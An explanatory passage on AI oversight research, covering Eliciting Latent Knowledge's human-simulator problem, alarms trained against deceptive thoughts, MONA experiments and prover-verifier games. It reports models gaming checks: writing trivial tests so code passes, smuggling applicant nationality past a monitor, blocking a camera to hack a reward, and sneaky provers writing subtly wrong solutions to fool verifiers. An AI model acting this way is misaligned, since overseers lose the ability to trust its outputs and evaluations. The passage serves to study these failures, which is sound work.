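The looser standards avoid part of this problem. The foresight standard uses the doctor's actual rating of the action, so nobody has to work out what she would have thought in other circumstances. The explanation standard only requires that she can follow the inference, so it doesn't matter that it seems obvious once she has seen it. But someone still has to notice if the model leaves the real reason out of its explanation.

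### The human simulator

Training on human judgements can go wrong even if every label is correct. To get truthful answers about the diamond, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the internal state of the SmartVault's predictor and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on situations they fully understand and hope it will also answer truthfully in situations they don't.

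Two very different reporters could do equally well in training. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state and reports where the diamond is. A human simulator answers as a person would after seeing only the expected footage. The two agree when people can see what happened. But if a thief has taken the diamond and left a perfect picture of it on the screen, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

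Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 20 of them wrong, a perfect translator disagrees with 20 labels, while a perfect simulator copies the mistakes and disagrees with none.

Christiano and colleagues want to avoid the human simulator, but its answer meets the imitation standard because it is the conclusion the human would have reached. A trainer who judged the system only by its answers would think the restriction was working, even though the underlying predictor still represented the theft and the system also contained a detailed model of its overseer's errors.

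The two reporters can score identically, so Christiano and colleagues look for an additional penalty that would fall more heavily on the simulator, starting with a penalty on complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. Training that favours shorter descriptions could therefore select the translator.

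The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human's model of the world, which stays the same size, but the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. Translation is fairly simple if the predictor represents solid bodies. It becomes more complicated if the predictor represents molecules, then atoms, then fields, and at some point the translator may be more complex than a model of human reasoning.

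A penalty on computation time relies on a similar difference. The simulator has to reason through the human's whole picture of the situation to answer even one question, whereas the translator may only have to look up the answer. Size is again a problem, since finding the right variables in a predictor with 10¹³ of them could take a lot of computation. But the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and this advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger.

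Whether the translator needs less computation than the simulator depends on the training questions. If the questions require only easy human reasoning, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a large enough predictor will take more. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them and the simulator can't do so with little computation. Neither might be able to answer a question about an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues think there is much more hope of overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones, because someone might design a set of questions that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

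*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge could answer early, while one that simulates a human's judgement would have to wait for the footage. The penalty can fail if the robber first tampers with the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, before it is settled whether he will take it. The quickest reporter might answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

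Another approach is to compare answers across cases. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks like a human simulator. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people can apply. Giving such answers might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues argue that it would not, but they describe their argument as "very far from watertight".

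These counterexamples, like the earlier one about cost, are worst cases. Christiano put the chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists at perhaps 50%, and the problem is still open in 2026. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and telling it which quality applies. At deployment, the developers ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. This relies on the model generalising to an evaluator better than any that supplied its labels, but the model could instead continue to satisfy evaluators who can be fooled.

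### Training that rewards silence

A penalty on outputs can favour a model that can work out more than its outputs show. Suppose 1,000 training cases each involve a drug interaction, and the overseeing doctor would have caught 900 of them. The model may act on those 900 but must leave the other 100 prescriptions unchanged. A model that cannot work out interactions gets 500 of the 900 right by recommending common substitutes, while one that can work them out gets 880 right. Both avoid the penalty by leaving the other 100 prescriptions unchanged. The second model scores higher, so training favours the ability to work out interactions together with a tendency to leave some of them out of its output.

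A model that withholds conclusions to avoid a penalty does not necessarily have bad intentions, just as a pharmacist may stay silent only because the doctor has not asked. But when a model does this, the trainer can infer little from a low rate of violations about what the model can work out or what it will do once the penalty no longer applies.

Penalising internal signals could have the same effect. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alarm that detects some of an AI's deceptive thoughts. They worry that engineers would retrain the AI every time the alarm went off, until the AI learned to hide those thoughts. The alarm would also stay quiet if the AI had stopped having them. Their argument doesn't establish which outcome is more likely, since that depends on which change is easier to produce by training. But once engineers have trained against the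 alarm, its silence is much weaker evidence that the AI has no deceptive thoughts.

### Keeping a subject out of a system's reach

A more drastic approach is to prevent a system from thinking about a chosen subject. The natural choice is its overseer, because a system that cannot predict her should have difficulty manipulating her.

In a simple version, an agent has to propose a cure for cancer to a human approver, who approves only plans that clearly describe one. The agent may ask to run any computation, and the results go on a list. A separate program, the predictor, is at least as good at forecasting as the agent and screens each request. It refuses any request whose result would improve its forecasts of the approver's answers by too much.

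Information theory can measure "too much". If the predictor assigns a 50% chance to the approver saying yes, its uncertainty is 1 bit. A result that raised the chance to 60% would reduce the uncertainty to 0.97 bits, and one that raised it to 90% would reduce it to 0.47 bits. If the limit on the reduction were 0.1 bits, the predictor would allow the first result and refuse the second. The limit has to apply to the whole list, because many small reductions add up.

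The argument for safety is that the agent could find a manipulative plan only by using the list to forecast the approver's reactions well. The predictor has the same list and is at least as good a forecaster, so it could forecast them too. But the predictor has rejected every result that would have made this possible. The agent could therefore reason about cancer at any length and still be unable to forecast the approver's reactions well.

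The scheme fails because a useful plan is one the approver would accept. A computation that finds a cure might raise the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 95%, so the predictor has to reject it. The designers could relax the check for some of the plans the approver might see, but the agent could then search those plans for a manipulative one.

The uncertainty measure can also mislead, because it can rise when the agent has learned a good deal about what the approver will decide. Suppose the approver either says yes, or says no and gives one of 16 equally likely reasons. If yes and no are equally likely, the total uncertainty is 3 bits. The decision contributes 1 bit, and the reason contributes 2, which is 4 bits multiplied by the 50% chance that he gives one. If a computation then shows that he will reject the plan with 90% probability, the decision's contribution falls to 0.47 bits but the reason's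 rises to 3.6, for a total of about 4.07.

Refusals also leak information, because they show the agent that the computation it requested was related to the approver. Making the predictor stronger can also backfire. If it could already forecast the approver perfectly, no result would improve its forecasts, so it would allow every request. The predictor also needs more time to read the list as it grows, and the extra computation may show that old results it had classified as harmless reveal a lot about the approver.

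An approved computation could be dangerous even if it has nothing to do with the approver, because it might contain a capable system that looks for weaknesses in the predictor and advises the agent on what to run next. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same danger for any agent that reasons about a complicated world. Such an agent may create other optimisers as subroutines, possibly unintentionally, and their goals may differ from its own. An agent may also need very little understanding of people to manipulate them, because a simple learning program could learn what persuades them, given plenty of data on their behaviour.

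The scheme also conflicts with the imitation standard. A model that isn't allowed to think about its overseer can't estimate what she would conclude, so it can't limit itself to conclusions she would have reached.

Other subjects are also hard to separate. A better method for inverting matrices would help the agent both design drugs and predict people, so a strict predictor might reject it. In general, thinking about one subject involves thinking about others, because things cause one another, are parts of one another, serve the same purposes, or work in similar ways. For example, understanding a computer requires understanding something about wires.

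Suppose the hospital tried to stop its model from reasoning about CYP2D6. This enzyme processes many other drugs, so the model would get worse at prescribing those too. It would still learn from other enzymes that one drug can block the breakdown of another, and it could work out the interaction between codeine and paroxetine again from a few facts about them. Such skills carry over even between subjects that have little else in common.

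A ban also has to specify what it forbids, and specifying a subject can make the model represent it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which models were told to ignore a concept while copying unrelated text. The concept appeared in the network less often than when the models were told to think about it, but more often than when they were given no instruction, in which case it almost never appeared. This evidence concerns instructions in a prompt. Training could in principle remove a subject without mentioning it to the finished model, but the trainer would still need to recognise the subject in all its forms.

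The entanglement argument gives reasons to expect that limiting a model would make it less capable, but it doesn't measure by how much. Some facts have few connections to others, so a model could probably forget which batch of tablets a company recalled without getting worse at medicine.

### Ability and incentive

Throttling tries to remove a model's ability to draw a conclusion. A trainer can instead remove the model's incentive to act on the conclusion. This does not require separating one subject from another, but it matters how the trainer removes the incentive.

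Suppose the hospital scores the model by how well patients recover, and the other painkiller earns 8 points while codeine earns 3. Using the interaction then gains the model 5 points. If the hospital deducts 10 points whenever an auditor catches the model using it, and the auditor catches 30% of cases, the expected penalty is 3 points and the model still gains 2. If the model hid its reasons better and the auditor caught only 10%, it would gain 4, so the penalty gives the model an incentive to hide its reasons.

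Now suppose the hospital ignores recovery and uses the doctor's advance rating, as the foresight standard requires. If she gives both painkillers 6 points, the model gains nothing by using the interaction or hiding it, so the hospital doesn't need an auditor to detect the inference. This works only for conclusions that don't affect the rating. A model that has worked out which recommendations this doctor likes can still score higher by using that knowledge.

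Removing the reward for using a conclusion also does not remove a habit the model already has. A model whose earlier training rewarded good medical advice may still recommend the better painkiller, because the doctor rates both drugs equally, so the recommendation does not reduce the model's reward.

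## Experiments that reward only what the overseer expects to work

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains models on multi-step tasks using ratings an overseer gives in advance. It is the main experimental test of the foresight standard.

Farquhar and colleagues built MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. For example, a model might weaken the test that will grade its work and then hand in work that passes only the weakened test. MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking, which takes only one undesired action, such as giving an answer that flatters the user.

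### Leaving later rewards out

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that each action maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on until the task ends. The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. Training reinforces an action that earns little now but leads to large rewards later, even if no one understands how it does so.

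MONA counts only the current step, as if γ were 0, and adds the overseer's forecast. Each action then maximises

I + A

where I is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The model can still learn actions that pay off much later, but only through the overseer's expectation that they will.

Suppose a hospital asks a model to write the criteria for judging a treatment and then to choose a treatment, which the hospital scores by those criteria. The overseer rates strict criteria 5, and the best treatment scores 6 under them. She rates lax criteria, which leave out side effects, 4, but a treatment can score 10 under them. With γ at 1, ordinary training adds the rating and the score, so it favours the lax criteria by 14 to 11. MONA compares only the ratings when it trains the first step, so it favours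 the strict criteria by 5 to 4. This works even if the overseer doesn't foresee how the model would exploit the lax criteria, as long as she rates them slightly lower.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about these incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The action affects the next state, which affects the current reward and the state after that, and so on. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step to the end. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, I and A.

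The approval is still on that list, so the agent can gain by getting the overseer to overrate an action. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A model that had developed a tendency to reward hack for some other reason could still set up a hack, even though MONA gives it no incentive to.

A second theorem compares MONA with imitation. If the approval equals the reward an expert would get by taking over after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. For example, suppose a doctor would normally order a blood test and expect a final reward of 6, but could get 8 if she took over after a scan. The agent learns to order the scan, although she would not have ordered it. The foresight standard can therefore allow more than the imitation standard. However, the proof assumes perfect forecasts and measures success by the same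 reward that the designers may have got wrong.

### Tests that were too easy to pass

To test whether the difference in incentives changes what models learn, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on Python problems. The model first wrote ten test cases for each problem. A fixed copy of the model then rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention whether they covered the whole problem. Finally, the model wrote the program, and its main reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed.

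The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so ordinary training strongly favored easy tests over good ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve most such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They ran each method with ten random seeds and measured true performance with better tests that the model had not written.

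Both methods used the same ratings. The agent from ordinary training earned a higher observed reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on the better tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a program that sorts a list, the agent tested it only on the numbers 1 to 5, already in order. Its program then returned the list unchanged. This passed every test and scored 0.016 points more than the correct program, because it was eight characters shorter and long code carried a small penalty. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to programs that returned a constant.

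It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. Filan (2025) raised this in an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's designers. A trivial test is correct and easy to write, so it should score as well as a thorough one if only correctness is rated. Lindner replied that the model does not tend to write trivial tests at the start, and that MONA does not push it towards them. But he thought the main reason was probably that the rating model gave fuller tests higher scores, even though it was instructed to rate only correctness.

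The experiment is good evidence that a slight preference in the overseer is enough once later rewards cannot outweigh it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the overseer has no preference, because the team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the rating model a fair stand-in for a human, who would also find it odd to see one test repeated ten times.

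### A loan decision with a known price

The researchers designed the next experiment so that they knew exactly how much a forbidden inference could improve accuracy. They generated loan applications and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then flipped a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore matched the final label 70% of the time, and nationality matched it 100% of the time.

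A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that used nationality could reach 1. Obeying the rule therefore lowered the best possible average by 0.6 points per application, or 30 percentage points of accuracy. In general, if the permitted evidence gives the right answer with probability q, the loss is 2(1 − q) points. If the researchers had flipped only 5% of the labels, the loss would have been 0.1 points.

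The researchers chose how much the restriction would lower the score, so the result doesn't show how much it would reduce performance in real lending or medicine. They also considered the lower score the better outcome because it was fairer. Nationality was easy for the overseer to understand, so the experiment tests whether training can keep a model from using an inference she has ruled out. It doesn't test what happens with an inference she could not follow.

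The model first had to summarise the application without mentioning nationality. A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalised any mention or hint of nationality. The model then saw only the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The researchers ran each method with five seeds.

The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality. The ordinary agent scored well above that because it had learned to get nationality past the monitor. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. Yet the monitor penalized both agents by less than 0.002 on a scale that went up to 1, so a developer who looked only at the monitor would have thought they were equally compliant.

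The experiment is better evidence that rewarding results teaches a model to pass useful information to its later steps than that the penalty taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned points for discussing nationality, but the agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

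To test how much the two steps depended on each other, the researchers also gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let the copy decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy earned nearly as much reward as the agent, so the reward came mainly from the content of the summaries. Later the agent earned considerably more than the copy because it had learned to read its own summaries. Ordinary training thus first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, then a higher-reward hack that needed both.

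The MONA agent may have done well partly because the task was easy. Filan asked how it wrote useful summaries when its reward for them did not depend on their usefulness. Lindner pointed out that each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts and that the summary could be any length, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He would expect some loss with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also rated whether a summary contained the information needed for the decision.

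Filan also worried that the summaries could leak nationality by accident. They might differ slightly between Welsh and English applicants, and MONA still rewards the second step for detecting the difference. Lindner thought stronger training might well produce this, but he expected it to be less of a problem when the forbidden information is more complex than a choice between two nationalities.

### How far ahead the agent may plan

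Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. It can hack the task by blocking the camera's view with one box and then getting both into the hole. An intended route of 6 moves would earn 0.94 points, and a hack of 15 moves would earn 1.85.

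The approval came from an expert program that always pushed in just one box. For each move, the researchers calculated how much reward this expert would earn if it took over afterwards. Blocking the camera didn't bring the expert closer to finishing, so that move earned no extra approval.

They then varied how many steps of future reward the agent counted, from 1, which is MONA, to 50, the length of a full episode. The agent that counted one step never learned the hack. As the number of steps grew, agents first hacked from starting positions where the hack brought reward quickly, and eventually they hacked every time.

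Noise in the approval made the agent worse at the task, though the agent could compensate by planning further ahead itself. Noise did not change how many moves the hack needed to raise the agent's reward. So more noise narrowed the range of planning horizons that produced good behaviour by raising its lower end. Lindner told Filan that the range was still fairly wide, perhaps from 5 to 15 steps, and that he had expected noise to do more damage.

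Random noise is a mild kind of error, however. Filan pointed out that a human overseer's mistakes are likely to follow a pattern, and Lindner agreed that systematic bias could be more of a problem. The worst bias would favour exactly the moves that set up a hack. Nobody has yet shown how common such biases are.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether MONA can remove a behavior the agent already has. They took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box, about as quickly as a network that started from scratch. This probably worked because the overseer preferred the direct route. A detour to the camera takes extra moves and leaves the expert further from finishing, so it scores lower.

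An agent with a longer horizon is not always stronger than one with a shorter horizon. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that counts the first two compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path. Similarly, the first move of a long hack might happen to look good to an agent with a short horizon. Because of such cases, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out hacks above a certain length, although they think an agent is unlikely to carry one out by chance.

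They also tried an auction in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it. But the ordinarily trained agents tried various ways of colluding and then went back to bidding up to their limits, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Approval that depends on results

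MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used that decision's score as the summary's approval. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but hacking returned, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. The agent was now rewarded for influencing the frozen copy instead of for cooperating with its own later step.

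The approval in the grid also came from working out how someone else would finish the task, but it did no harm there because the expert pushes in one box no matter what the agent has prepared. In the loan experiment, what the agent wrote could influence the frozen model. Simulating the rest of the task is therefore safe only if whoever finishes it would not complete the hack, even unknowingly. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about a human overseer who completes the task in a simulator. If the agent can nudge her into finishing a hack without noticing, training will reward the nudge.

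An overseer who consults results loses more of MONA's protection the closer her information is to what really happened. If the AI system itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator at least does not reward hacks that depend on something it leaves out. If the overseer lets the plan run in the real world and scores the outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Some training methods also bring in results automatically, by working backwards from the final answer to compute a score for each step. Farquhar and colleagues rule out these methods as a source of approval.

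Results could still get back into training more slowly, through doctors' own experience. In the hospital example, readmissions fall only because the sickest patients go elsewhere. Doctors who saw the figures might revise their guidelines and come to expect the drug combination to work. They would then approve it in advance, in good faith, and the next round of training would reinforce it. A strict foresight standard could not let the overseer learn from the results of the model's own actions until somebody had checked those results by other means.

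Developers would probably train another model to supply the approval, because people cannot rate millions of steps. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid. He first extracted exact figures from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent, with approval from the ideal expert, hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures make the original result more precise but do not independently confirm it, because Heath did not repeat the full training runs.

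He then replaced the expert with two simple classifiers. One predicted the chance that the agent would end up behaving as intended, and the other the chance that it would end up hacking. The difference between the two was the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

| Source of reward | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
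| MONA, ideal expert | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is not a reliable estimate of how much learned approval reduces performance, because the 11.9% run lasted only 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one seed. The absence of hacking is equally inconclusive because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely pushes a box into the hole has few opportunities to cheat. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to train on. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise the hack, so this kind of approval assumes some of the knowledge that MONA is supposed to do without.

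### Foreseeing the score but not the route

Richard Ngo argued in a 2020 critique of myopic training, which Filan put to Lindner, that an overseer who never looks at results still imagines them, and that an AI system can exploit her imagination too. Suppose the system is writing a book, and the overseer rates the first paragraph by thinking about how the book will turn out. She imagines a book that she likes and that sells well, and doesn't realise that it will be propaganda in favour of AI. She approves the paragraph, so training that optimises only one step at a time still rewards the first step of a long-range plan to influence people.

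Lindner accepted that a scheming policy of this kind could be optimal under MONA, but replied that training is unlikely to find it. He thought the argument assumes a model that already plans far ahead and is trying to outwit its overseer, and that MONA gives a model no incentive to start doing this.

Filan was not fully convinced and suggested a way small steps could lead there. Suppose an AI system makes chemicals, and by accident one of them is mildly intoxicating. The overseer foresees that he will feel good after taking it and will give it a high rating. He takes this as a sign that the chemical is good and approves it now. The next version can earn slightly more by being slightly more intoxicating. Filan called the story unrealistic. Lindner did not object to its logic, but said the later reward was leaking into the approval, and the question was how often this would happen.

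Filan then described the general case. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a hack will score well has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees both the high score and the bad way of getting it will reject the hack. The danger is an overseer who correctly predicts the good result but misses how the system will bring it about.

Better forecasting can lead an overseer to approve more hacks. Suppose she foresees a hack's high score with probability f and, having foreseen it, also sees what is wrong with probability w. She then approves the hack because of its expected score with probability f(1 − w). If f is 0.1 and w is 0, she approves 10% of such hacks. A forecasting service that gives no reasons might raise f to 0.9 and w to 0.3, and she would then approve 63%. If the service explained its forecasts well enough to raise both numbers to 0.95, she would approve about 5%.

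Under the assisted standard, the overseer might rely on a prediction market, and Lindner agreed that Filan's problem could arise there. For human overseers, he thought the two safe cases were more likely than the dangerous one. He found it hard to imagine a realistic scenario in which someone predicts the future very well but misses the bad route.

In Filan's example, an AI system sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer finds the target sensible and correctly expects it to be met, but she cannot foresee how. She could refuse to approve anything that pursues targets of its own, but Filan noted that such things are hard to recognise, since even asking a friend for help could count. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves whatever serves the target is in effect rewarding the outcome in advance through her approval. He said designers have to avoid this,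 but he had no general method for doing so.

### What a single step can still do

The programming experiment also allowed a hack that MONA was not meant to prevent. After writing its tests, the model could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The model sometimes did this in both kinds of training, but more often in ordinary training. The researchers discouraged it with the penalty for long code, because handling each test separately makes a program longer.

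They were able to do this because they had noticed the hack. The argument for MONA is that single-step hacks are usually easier to notice and fix. In one step, a model has fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation, and it starts from a situation the overseer understands. Once the model has moved far from that situation, the overseer may come to trust the numerical score more than her own judgement. This is a practical argument rather than a guarantee, since a persuasive answer can still mislead an overseer in a single step.

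The designer also decides what counts as a single step. If an agent works on a computer for an hour before anyone rates it, it can weaken a test and exploit the weakness within the same step, and MONA will not separate the two actions. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. A longer step lets the agent find better strategies, as long as the overseer can still judge what it did. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a strongly superhuman system might need very short steps, and that nobody would know exactly how short.

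Some remedies for single-step hacking conflict with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they score it. A rater who sees that bad advice leads to a bad purchase is less likely to reward the advice for sounding pleasant. But the rater's approval then depends on results again, which restores the incentive for multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep results out of the approval and use better oversight to catch flattery.

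### What the method costs and when to use it

A MONA agent will almost always earn less observed reward than an ordinarily trained agent, because only ordinary training maximises total reward. The MONA agent did better on the true measure in the programming experiment, but Farquhar and colleagues had designed that task so that the observed reward was wrong. Where the reward is accurate, as in Go, MONA can only make performance worse, and the researchers think a MONA agent would find it hard or impossible to learn something like AlphaGo's 37th move.

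Lindner still expects MONA to allow performance well above human level. He often reads student research proposals that he thinks are excellent but would not have come up with himself. An agent trained on his ratings might become a better researcher than he is, and ratings from better researchers could improve it further. He does not claim that it would match what ordinary training could achieve with a correct reward. Filan suggested measuring this gap by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur.

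Approval also takes a lot of work to produce. In Lindner's example, the overseer rates an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of rating the result after a day. An eight-hour task would then need eight judgements instead of one, and for each she would have to predict where the work is heading. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expert knowledge and careful labelling, and that every component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. However, Lindner's team found that MONA sometimes helped an agent discover good first steps sooner, which made its later exploration more productive.

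MONA may add few drawbacks for ordinary chatbots, because developers who train on human ratings usually optimise one response at a time, which Lindner describes as more or less MONA already. The drawbacks arise when developers train agents on long tasks, where multi-step hacking also becomes possible.

For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers monitor more and change the reward whenever someone noticed a hack, instead of using MONA. Google DeepMind's general safety plan, published that April, also favours better oversight. The advice to wait before using MONA assumed that developers could detect and correct hacks before the hacks did catastrophic harm.

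To show how this assumption could fail, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A simple scanner would catch the malicious code, but if developers trained the agent against the scanner, ordinary reinforcement learning might teach it to disguise the code. MONA would not, because an overseer who had never thought about disguised code would see no reason to rate it more highly. Farquhar and colleagues recommend reconsidering the advice as models become more capable, especially if models seem able to copy themselves. Even before then, they would consider MONA when developers cannot accept even rare hidden failures of a safety property and do not trust their monitor to find them all.

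Newer agents still hack in ways that developers can see. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents, during training, obtained the reference source code directly instead of doing the intended work. The developers noticed and took steps to prevent it, as Farquhar and colleagues advised for such cases. But such a report can include only hacks that someone noticed, so it cannot show that monitoring is still enough.

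No published test of MONA seems to have used a language model larger than Gemini 1.5 Flash. In both language-model experiments, the overseer was a copy of the agent's starting model, so neither tested an agent far more capable than its overseer. Lindner said in 2025 that the follow-up he most wanted was a realistic demonstration. His team had begun with more complex tasks, but the agents of the time explored them too poorly for training to work. He expected newer models to make such experiments much easier.

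## Experiments that require solutions a weaker judge can check

MONA depends on what the overseer expects to work. The explanation standard also allows conclusions that nobody foresaw, if the overseer can check the argument for them. Researchers have tested this mainly in mathematics, using a weaker AI model or a person with limited time as the judge.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution legible if a judge can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers and not for readability. The model became more accurate, but it started to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct.

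### The prover-verifier game

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover's instructions give it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training goes as follows:

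1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to score the correct ones higher. The researchers know the right answers, so they can label every solution.
2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems, in both roles, and earns reward according to the verifier's score and whether the solution suits its role.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state, and begin the next round.

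The sneaky prover's role is to find incorrect solutions that fool the verifier, so that the next verifier can train on them. A verifier trained only on honest attempts might learn to trust neat layout, and a prover could then earn reward for incorrect solutions that are neatly laid out.

These tricks became more subtle. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round had the right steps but gave 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Shawna's age should have been 3 × 3, but both multiplications are correct, so a judge who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

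A solution's reward depends on how its verifier score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose two solutions in the helpful role both score 2 points above average, but only one is correct. The correct one gets a reward of 2 and the other gets −2. Every solution that scores below average gets −1, so a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier gets no more than an unconvincing wrong one. This fits the explanation standard, which excludes conclusions the overseer can't follow, but it also weakens the incentive to solve problems whose solutions are hard to explain.

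Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which role had written a solution instead of checking the mathematics.

In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues call these properties completeness and soundness. They prove that a stable outcome of the game has both if a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, so the experiment could only look for an approximation.

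To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers that played only the sneaky role. After the first round of the game, none could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, but a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The tests covered only a few kinds of attack, and a model with a different design might find others.

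### Measuring the legibility tax

The game made the helpful prover more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other trained model's at 80%, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI's summary of the experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), says the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model's accuracy was about 40%.

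The researchers also paid 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, allowing 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. By the end of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model. The prover had learned to convince a small model, without any training on human judgements, and people also found its solutions easier to check.

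The evidence about dishonest solutions is weaker. Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds, which suggests that tricks that fool a small verifier also fool people. But this was a pilot study with 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their answers. The same pilot found no significant improvement in human accuracy when the prover had no assigned role and only tried to convince the verifier.

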